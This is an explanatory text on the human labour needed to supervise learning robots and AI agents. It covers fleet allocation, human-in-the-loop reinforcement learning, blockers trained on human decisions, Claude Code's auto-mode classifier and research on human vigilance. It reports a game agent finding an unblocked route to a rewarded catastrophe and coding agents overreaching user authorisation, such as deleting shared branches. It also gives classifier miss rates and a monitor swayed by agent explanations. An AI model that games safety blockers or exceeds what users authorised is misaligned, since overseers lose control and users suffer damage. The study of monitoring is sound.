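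Human time includes every step that anyone spends helping a robot. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and one unit of human time was 100 steps. If 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks and ten people spend a total of 50,000 steps helping them, the return is 0.1 × 2,000/501, or about 0.40. Completing the same tasks with half the help would raise the return to about 0.80.

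Time spent waiting for a call does not count as human time, although an employer pays for it. An accident lowers the return only through the lost reward and the time it takes to get the robot working again. A method that prevents a collision by using more human time can therefore score worse than one that lets it happen. Hoque and colleagues note that where safety is critical, the objective could instead be to reduce such failures.

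Their allocation rule works as follows at each time step:

1. The algorithm gives every robot a priority score.
2. A person who is in the middle of a physical reset, or has not yet spent a set minimum time on a takeover, stays with that robot.
3. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has high priority.
4. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

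The minimum intervention time stops people from switching quickly between robots. Hoque and colleagues propose a scoring scheme that puts robots that have already failed and stopped first, then those that are uncertain what to do, then those that are likely to fail soon. At the start of training, people leave the failed robots where they are, because steering the others teaches the shared policy more. This order makes sense for finishing many tasks, but on a street, a robot that is about to hit someone should come before one that is stuck on a verge.

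The main experiment used 100 simulated robots for 10,000 steps on three tasks: a humanoid and a four-legged robot had to walk, and a robotic hand had to turn a cube. The new scheme achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. However, the ten supervisors were fully trained programs, which never got tired or needed time to understand a scene. The scheme also made the robotic hand drop the cube more often. Hoque and colleagues suspect that quick resets gave a poor policy more chances to fail.

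Two people then supervised four physical arms that pushed small cubes to target positions, steering them over the internet. The new scheme performed only slightly better. One likely reason is that a person may push a cube in any of several equally good ways. A policy that learns from such data will be uncertain which way to choose, and will request help even when any of them would work.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) uses a policy that scores every possible action instead of predicting a single one, so it can rate two different actions as equally good. The robot calls for help when the scores from two such policies, trained on different samples of the data, diverge. In a simulated maze with two equally good ways around an obstacle, ordinary behavioural cloning averaged the two and got stuck in all 100 trials, while IIFL succeeded in all 100 after training with a supervisor. In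 a physical test with four arms and two people, IIFL's return on human effort was 4.5 times that of the alternatives.

The *Fleet-DAgger* model also assumes that people understand a robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly. These assumptions set L to zero in the burden formula, although L matters most when a few people serve many robots.

### How reinforcement learning uses corrections

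The robots described earlier in this section only imitate people. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also learns from its own trials, so it can become better than the person who corrects it. Preparation takes little time. An operator collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in around five minutes, and a classifier trained on these images awards a point when the robot completes the task. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

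During training, the operator watches the arm and can take over with a six-way joystick called a SpaceMouse. The system keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for everything the robot does. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, the learner samples each corrected step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

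Operators must also avoid helping too much. If the operator completes the insertion every time the robot moves its part near a slot, the robot learns that being near the slot leads to success, although it would have failed alone. Its value estimates become too high and training becomes unstable. The researchers therefore recommend making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

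With the same amount of human data, reinforcement learning did much better than imitation. Imitation inserted a memory card into a computer in 29% of attempts and took 8.3 seconds, for example, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% and took 4.8 seconds. The arm also assembled delicate computer parts during training without damaging them. As well as the person, a low-level controller served as a safeguard, limiting the arm's movements enough for it to try random actions safely.

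Some tasks are too fast for a person to correct the robot midway. When the robot had to knock a single block out of a tower with a whip, the researchers gave it 30 demonstrations at the start and did not try to intervene.

How much a correction helps depends on the learning algorithm. Gong and colleagues, who improved the policies of a mobile robot with an arm, trained HG-DAgger, an imitation method, on similarly sparse human corrections. Average success fell from 39.2% to 6.7% because the policy overfitted to the small amount of data. Their own method, which raised average success to 75.0%, treats a correction as evidence that the person's action was better than the robot's and combines this with what the robot learns from its own attempts. Reducing corrections while using pure imitation may therefore leave a robot worse than it was at the start.

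### Automating the corrections

In 2026, several systems took over much of the operator's work at the controls. AutoSERL, which Liu and colleagues built after studying why operators step in, needs only one demonstration. It compares the arm's position with a moving section of the demonstrated path, which advances over time. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from this section, the system steers it back to within 5 millimetres, but never towards a part of the path already passed. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL stops all help after the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

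The resulting policies succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks, including inserting plugs and hanging up a spoon. Training took 8 to 45 minutes. It was faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, equally fast on two, and two minutes slower on one. On one task, the policy needed 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration, so it had learned to do more than follow the demonstrated path.

AutoSERL's parts depend on each other. Without the replay, it did worse than the same learner with no help, because the steering sometimes brought the arm close to a position where it got stuck. When the help never ended, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined. People still had to label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the path avoids only obstacles that were present during the demonstration.

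*UniIntervene* recognises stalled progress without following a fixed path. Its model estimates how close the robot is to success as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculates

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ),

where ΔV is the change in V at one step, ε = 0.005 is the expected progress per step, and the sum covers the last eight steps, with less weight (γ = 0.9) on older ones. Suppose an arm has stayed at V = 0.3 for eight steps. The sum is about 0.028, so R is about 0.02. If V had instead risen by 0.01 at every step to reach 0.3, R would be about −0.02. The system steps in when its estimate of R reaches zero. It searches a memory of earlier runs for a similar situation that ended well, and steers the arm towards the state that the earlier run reached.

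Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. Each system made 20 attempts per task, or 100 in total, so the seven-point gap in success could be due to chance. The fall in human control was much larger and occurred on every task.

This measure counts only the time at the controls, but someone still has to watch for unsafe or unfamiliar situations. In an hour of training, the operator would steer for about 9 minutes instead of 21 but would have to pay attention for the full hour in both cases. The figures also leave out the work that went into the earlier runs the system used to build its value estimates and memory.

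*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, learns during training when to help. Its scheduler can leave control to the learning policy, steer the arm towards a demonstrated path, or run a program of prepared movements based on the estimated positions of objects. Each use of help has a small penalty. The scheduler might still come to rely on the program and fail to detect that the policy has improved, so the system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while. These periods become longer when the policy does well.

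| System | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from about 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate rose from zero to 88%. People or programs were still helping in 56% of steps, averaged over all tasks and the whole of training. The system had replaced human help with automatic help from programs that engineers had to write. When Lin and colleagues removed the prepared movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

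AutoSERL did worse here than in its own experiments. In one attempt, the gripper closed without the ring, but AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path and continued without it. A single successful demonstration contains no example of dropping something and trying again.

The share of human control also depends on the operator and the set-up. Both *UniIntervene* papers tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard, and it succeeded in 85% of attempts in each. People controlled 30.5% of the training steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. These shares are therefore suitable for comparing systems only within one experiment, and neither is a sound basis for predicting the hours for a new task.

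### Resets as a separate cost

These percentages don't include the work of resetting the task after each attempt. For each HIL-SERL task, either a scripted movement or a person restored the starting position. The researchers also made some tasks easier to reset. For example, they counted a memory card as inserted before its lock clicked shut, so that the arm could pull it out again.

*Fleet-DAgger* distinguishes resets that a robot can carry out itself from hard resets, which need a person. A remote operator can steer a delivery robot when its navigation fails, but cannot set it upright after it tips over. A company with remote operators therefore also needs people near the robots, so the number of operators understates the staff it needs.

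Reset-free learning reduces this work by teaching the robot to return to the start itself. Some methods train the robot on a pair of tasks that undo each other, such as putting a cube into a tray and taking it out. Others teach the robot to prefer actions it can reverse, or train a separate policy for returning to familiar situations.

For the delivery robot, the reverse task is crossing back. Suppose it practises 2,000 crossings, which take about 17 hours. If a person needs a minute to carry it back after each one, the carrying takes another 33 hours. If the robot drives back by itself, the return trip counts as practice. If it gets stuck once in every 100 crossings, someone has to fetch it 20 times, which takes 20 minutes in total. The supervisor still has to watch every crossing, because a van is just as dangerous on the way back.

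A robot can also avoid resets without learning much. An arm that hovers above a cube for an hour, for example, needs no reset but makes no progress. *UniIntervene* points out that methods of this kind can detect whether a robot can return to its starting position, but not whether it is making progress on the task. Stall detection and reset-free learning therefore reduce different parts of the human supervisor's work, and a long training run may need both.

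### Which labour each method saves

| Method | Time at the controls | Time watching | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Falls as the policy improves | No saving | Collisions and road departures after training |
| ThriftyDAgger | Can rise | Saved between calls | Completed tasks |
| Fleet-DAgger | One correction teaches every robot | Saved between calls | Completed tasks, falls and drops |
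| HIL-SERL | Falls as the policy improves | No saving | Completed tasks and speed |
| AutoSERL | Replaced by automatic help | Someone still judges each attempt | Completed tasks and training time |
| UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ | Mostly replaced by automatic help | Someone still guards against danger | Completed tasks and human control |
| Reset-free learning | Saves handling, not steering | No saving | Varies |

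Only the methods in which robots call for help free the supervisor to do something else. These methods also depend most on the robot recognising its own difficulties, and they were tested in simulators or on slow arms handling cubes and cables, where a missed call led to a failed attempt. A missed call on a street could kill someone, so a company could not adopt this arrangement based on these results.

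Systems that automate corrections have mostly removed the need for people to help the robot learn. In *UniIntervene++*, the remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The ring task took 131 minutes to train, and a person was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Those seconds may have included the only moments when the arm was about to break something. Someone had to watch for more than two hours to make those takeovers, and people find it hard to watch reliably for rare events.

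Researchers could measure safety more directly by recording the reason for each takeover. Suppose an operator takes over five times in a two-hour session, four times because the arm has stalled and once because it is about to crush a part. An automatic helper that clears all four stalls would cut takeovers by 80%, but the arm would still crush about one part every two hours if nobody were watching. By the 3/p rule, showing that this rate had fallen below one part in 100 hours would take 300 hours, or 150 such sessions, with a frozen policy and no need for anyone to prevent damage.

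## Training an automatic overseer from human decisions

A person who watches a robot arm for two hours and steers it for 24 seconds spends nearly all of that time deciding not to intervene. A blocker trained on these decisions could take over from the person. Saunders and colleagues tested this idea on three Atari games in 2017. In 2026, Anthropic similarly replaced a person with a classifier in Claude Code, its programming agent, but that classifier follows written rules instead of copying one person's decisions.

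### How a blocker learns from a person

In the 2017 experiments, a person controlled the connection between the learner and the game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the learner received a penalty. The program stored every screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked it. Each experiment had three phases:

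1. For about 4.5 hours, a beginner agent played a slowed-down game while one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions.
2. The game paused while a neural network learned to predict the person's decisions from the screen and the proposed action.
3. The network took over as the blocker, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. Letting a dangerous action through (a false negative) is a catastrophe, while stopping a harmless one (a false positive) only slows the learner down. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. Suppose the delivery robot's blocker gives 0.2 to advancing into a wide gap in traffic and 0.7 to advancing in front of a van.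 The robot never crosses if the threshold is 0.1, but raising it to 0.3 lets the robot use the wide gaps while still preventing it from driving in front of the van.

A test on held-out labels is a weak check for rare false negatives. If the researchers had set aside 30 of the 120 dangerous attempts in Pong and the blocker had stopped all 30, they could have concluded from the 3/p rule only that its miss rate was probably below 10%.

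The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent had at least one option. That rule would be risky on a real street, where every remaining option might be dangerous.

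### Results in three games

Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with human and then automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

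Blocking did not appear to hinder learning. The protected agents improved faster and scored better than agents that received only penalties.

In Road Runner, the agent died once in 10,000 frames instead of once in 200. A delivery robot that failed at the lower rate per decision would still cause almost two catastrophes an hour.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not learned from, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game. A company could therefore reuse a blocker when it changes its learning algorithm, at least where the danger always looks the same, as it does in Pong.

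Space Invaders nearly required far more labelling. After the person blocked some shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. It rarely moved under the other two barriers, so the blocker had no examples of shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

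### Why an early blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual way of dying, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

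Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because the top of the screen looked different from the rest of its training data. The failure came late because the agent first had to find this route by chance, and the extra points then made it repeat the route. A blocker's average miss rate on old data therefore doesn't predict its miss rate during later training. If a blocker misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and that action earns extra reward, the agent may learn to take it in every game.

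The researchers then checked the 20,000 labelled frames for mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker. The corrections took less than a tenth of the original labelling time and reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers found some of the mistakes by looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with the person's label. A delivery company could check its supervisor's decisions in the same way. If a blocker disagreed with the supervisor about 1% of 12,000 recorded crossings, reviewing those 120 crossings would take an hour, compared with 100 hours for the original supervision.

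In later work, test results again looked better than safety during training. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers for an agent that had to cross a small island without entering the water. One blocker learned from human decisions about an ordinary trial-and-error learner, and the other from human decisions about a planner that used a learned model to predict the results of its moves.

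| Steps the person oversaw | Planner's data: dangerous moves blocked | Planner's data: all decisions correct | Trial-and-error data: dangerous moves blocked | Trial-and-error data: all decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 78% | 98% | 57% |
| 750 | 92% | 85% | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 96% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The blocker trained on 750 steps of trial-and-error data stopped every dangerous move, but its other scores imply that it also stopped almost nine in ten harmless moves. Blockers trained on the planner's data were better, probably because that data covered a better mix of situations.

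For the training runs, Prakash and colleagues used blockers trained on 1,000 steps of human data. The agent that started from the planner's experience still entered the water 22 times with a blocker, compared with 100 times without one, although the blocker trained on the planner's data had missed no dangerous moves in its test. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of blocking as the agent's behaviour changes. This adds labour beyond their formula's estimate for the first period.

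### Why a penalty could not replace the blocker

Saunders and colleagues tested whether agents would still avoid catastrophes without protection after receiving penalties for thousands of blocked actions. A person protected the agents at first, and afterwards they received only a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never fell to zero. Space Invaders is weaker evidence because the learning algorithm there limited every reward and penalty to one point.

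To find the cause, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone while the blocker was active. They did this with the agent's learning, the randomness in its choices, or both switched off.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
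| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced attempts with or without randomness. During learning, the policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. This fits the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. At 0.012 attempts per game, an agent without a blocker would enter the zone about once in 80 games. The blocker's network did not change after the labelling, so it could not forget in this way.

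### Checking the predicted path

The 2017 blocker judged only the next action, so it suited dangers that a last-moment correction could prevent. The method of Xu and colleagues in *Look Before You Leap* combines a blocker with a learned model of how the environment responds. Before each action, it does the following:

1. Several copies of the learned model predict what will happen over the next few steps if the agent keeps following its current policy.
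2. Several blockers, trained on the same human labels, score every predicted step. The method averages the scores for each step and takes the highest average.
3. If this value is below a threshold, the agent acts as it intended.
4. Otherwise a planner takes over. It generates 128 possible sequences of actions and improves them over several rounds, looking for high reward, low danger scores and distance from known unsafe situations. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then the whole check starts again.

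Suppose the delivery robot is approaching the kerb too fast. The average scores for the next three predicted steps are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.97. With a threshold of 0.96, the planner brakes now, although the next step is harmless.

The method has to look far enough ahead that the agent still has time to stop. In one task, a puck moved at up to 0.025 units per step and could change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needed about 0.16 units to stop from full speed. The method looked ten steps ahead, which covers 0.25 units at that speed. In a second version, the puck could stop within one step, and looking one step ahead was enough. Looking further ahead than necessary barely reduced catastrophes and took more computation.

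Xu and colleagues compared their method with a version of the 2017 scheme that had the same blocker and planner but did not look ahead. Both methods worked when the puck could stop at once. In the other four tasks, the version that did not look ahead could not prevent catastrophes effectively, while the full method allowed far fewer, and close to zero with the slow puck. The full method also gave the learner a penalty that grew with the danger score, and stored unsafe experiences separately so the learner kept practising on them.

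However, training a model first requires data. In these experiments, the agent took random actions for the first 100,000 steps, which a real robot could do only under close supervision. The engineers must also know roughly how long an agent takes to recover from a dangerous situation. Ten steps are enough for a puck, but a robot that leaves its depot with a weak battery needs more.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

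Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second language model decides instead of the user. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions in August.

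Most routine actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the program decides:

1. It applies fixed rules that the user or their organisation has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit those in the folder it is working in. Sensitive files, such as those that control the project's version history, are an exception.
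3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

Anthropic lets edits within the project skip review because a developer can inspect and reverse them later. When auto mode starts, the program also suspends any user rule that would allow almost every command, but keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests.

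The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the agent carries on. If it blocks the action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. The slow, compute-intensive check therefore runs only on the few actions that the first stage blocks.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence it. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. The monitor in the Mythos 5 incident had a similar weakness.

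When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program returns to asking the user. In the March version, a run with no user to ask ended at this point, but Anthropic later changed this so that the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

This fallback applies only to actions the classifier blocks. When the classifier lets a dangerous action through, nobody receives a request, so the user may learn of it only from the damage.

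### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had done or tried to do more than the user had authorised, and 1,000 invented attempts to send out confidential data. In one of the real cases, an agent tried to delete branches of code on a shared server after a vague request to clean up old ones.

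| | Ordinary actions blocked, per 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Invented data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 850 (8.5%) | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | About 9 (17%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second stage removes 810 of the 850 unnecessary blocks but also lets through five or six more of the 52 real cases. Without this stage, the fallback would make auto mode almost unusable, because the classifier would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 such actions. With the second stage, the rate falls to 0.4% and the classifier reaches the limit after about 5,000.

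The miss rate is much less certain than the rate of unnecessary blocks, because 52 is a small number. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The classifier missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30% for its miss rate. It may therefore miss anywhere from one such action in 11 to almost one in three. The interval for its block rate, based on 40 blocks in 10,000 actions, is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

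The formula accounts for chance variation but not for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The cases therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier could be better or worse at catching it. Anthropic's employees may also give their agents different work than other users do.

The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how often the agent attempts them. Suppose one in every 1,000 of its actions is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones, miss about two and block 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six would be justified, and a user who reviewed the blocks might get used to overruling them.

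In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Deleting a folder can be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted, so the classifier has to assess consent as well as danger. The Atari blockers did not have to assess consent, because entering the forbidden zone was always wrong.

Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. A later experiment with 1,053 paid testers compared the classifier with people approving requests.

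### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also compares manual approval with auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if the damage was at least comparable to deleting records from a live database. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

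These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If unflagged sessions contain no serious harm, the ranking reverses across all sessions whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. For example, if the systems flagged 10 in 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions.

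The users were not a random sample either. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, and those who chose auto mode, which was opt-in at the time, may have had different tasks or habits from those who kept manual approval. The grading model may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic gives only percentages, without the session counts needed to calculate a confidence interval. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested, so it does not depend on Anthropic's threshold for serious harm.

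The comparison is therefore encouraging but does not show that auto mode caused the difference. A stronger test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and review a sample drawn from all sessions, flagged or not.

### What people still have to do

A blocker trained on human decisions has to infer the intended rule from examples, because it never receives a statement of the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same approach in content moderation, where developers collect thousands of labelled examples and have to retrain the classifier when their policy changes. A prompted language model, such as the classifier in auto mode, instead takes the policy as input each time it makes a decision.

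| Human work | Classifier trained on labels | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Defining danger | Block or label dangerous actions | Write rules and describe what is trusted |
| Providing examples | Enough for training and testing | Enough for testing |
| Changing the definition | Relabel, retrain and test again | Edit the text and test again |
| Correcting errors | Check labels and adjust the threshold | Review blocks and add missing context |
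| Following changes in the agent | Supervise it again for a time | Test the classifier on the new behaviour |

Suppose a delivery company decides that its robots must not cross beside schools in the morning. Someone can add the rule to a prompted model by writing a sentence, whereas a trained blocker needs someone to label crossings under the new rule. But a model that reasons in words may be too slow to check five steering decisions a second, so the company might use it to check planned routes and use a small trained classifier to check steering.

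OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its models that read written rules, and that the rule-reading models need more time and computing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge the same text under several policies and get every judgement right. The larger of the two released models succeeded 46.3% of the time, and an internal model 52.2%. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

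OpenAI also trained the internal model by rewarding it for agreeing with labels from human experts. The model learned from these labels how to interpret policies in general, instead of learning one particular policy.

In auto mode, much of the remaining work is describing the organisation to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier at first treats only the agent's working folder and the code repositories connected to it as trusted. An administrator describes other trusted services in plain prose, much as they would to a new engineer. They can also add rules that no request can override, and rules that a user can override by asking for the exact action. When the classifier repeatedly blocks harmless work, some of this context is usually missing. In most sessions the classifier now gives a severity score without an explanation, so a person has to work out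 from the blocked command what to add.

Some decisions should not depend on the classifier. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions to an agent, which are only advice, from permission rules and isolated environments, which the software enforces. An organisation can forbid an action with a fixed rule that applies before the classifier runs, or require a person's approval every time the agent publishes code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

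Robots need similar exceptions. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), human attention is most informative before irreversible contact, in unfamiliar states, when signals about the outcome disagree, and when someone proposes changing a safety component. The paper also recommends recording separately whether a person prevented harm, provided a training example, judged an outcome or approved a change. In the 2017 scheme, a person who blocked a dangerous action both prevented harm and provided a training example. After the automatic blocker takes over, the person no longer prevents harm or supplies new labels.

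People still have to collect labelled cases to test an automatic overseer, even if it needs none for training. To measure a miss rate of around 17% to within three percentage points, Anthropic would need about 600 real cases of overreach, almost 12 times as many as it had. If an agent overreached once in 1,000 actions, those cases would be spread over about 600,000 actions, and someone would have to identify each case.

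## Measuring how well human supervisors catch mistakes

The estimates for the delivery robot assumed that its supervisor misses 1% of dangerous moves, but real supervisors can miss far more. In a 2026 experiment, people who approved commands for a programming agent missed 86% of the dangerous ones. Someone planning a training run therefore needs to know the supervisor's catch rate (the share of dangerous actions they stop) as well as how many hours the supervisor works.

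### Attention during long watches

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The sessions lasted over two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to avoid mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

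Mackworth found a clear decline in detection after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. The observer may become worse at telling danger from harmless events, or may simply want more evidence before raising the alarm. If H is the share of dangerous actions that a supervisor stops and F is the share of harmless ones, sensitivity is

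d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor stops 90% of dangerous moves and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. After some uneventful weeks, the supervisor becomes reluctant to interrupt and stops only 0.1% of harmless moves. With the same d′, the catch rate falls to 44%, although the supervisor can still recognise danger as well as before.

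Many of the studies that Klein and Feltmate review found this growing reluctance. In a 1969 experiment, targets made up between 2% and 36% of the events, and when targets were rare, people reported a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity often falls too, but later researchers argued that part of this fall is a statistical artefact or comes from periods when people stop paying attention altogether. *Beyond detection rate* warns that the catch rate alone cannot separate these causes, which may need different remedies. A break may help someone whose mind has wandered, while a reluctant supervisor may need to see danger more often.

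### The 2018 Uber test-car death

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it.

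The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, its software delayed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take control. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. The actual operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

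The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and earlier in the same trip the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on this stretch of road without consequence. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer, and the board concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

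The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, so a limit on shift length would not have prevented this lapse. The car was nominally supervised for the whole trip, but Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. A camera filmed the operator, but her supervisors said they rarely reviewed such videos.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that track the driver's gaze. The system alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. An external review also recommended unannounced checks. A gaze camera would have detected the phone use in Tempe, but it cannot measure whether a driver facing the road has noticed a pedestrian.

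### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran the command shown, so approving it had no effect.

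Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. A person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Adding a second overseer helps much less when both tend to overlook the same things.

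The result probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm them, and they did only one kind of task. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment also does not show whether everyone catches one in seven or a careful minority catches nearly all the ones they see.

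The decline during sessions is harder to interpret because it compares testers who saw the command early with others who saw it late. If fast, careless testers were more likely to reach 50 requests before the command appeared, they would explain some of the difference. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. It doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity to the difference between harmful and harmless commands is unknown.

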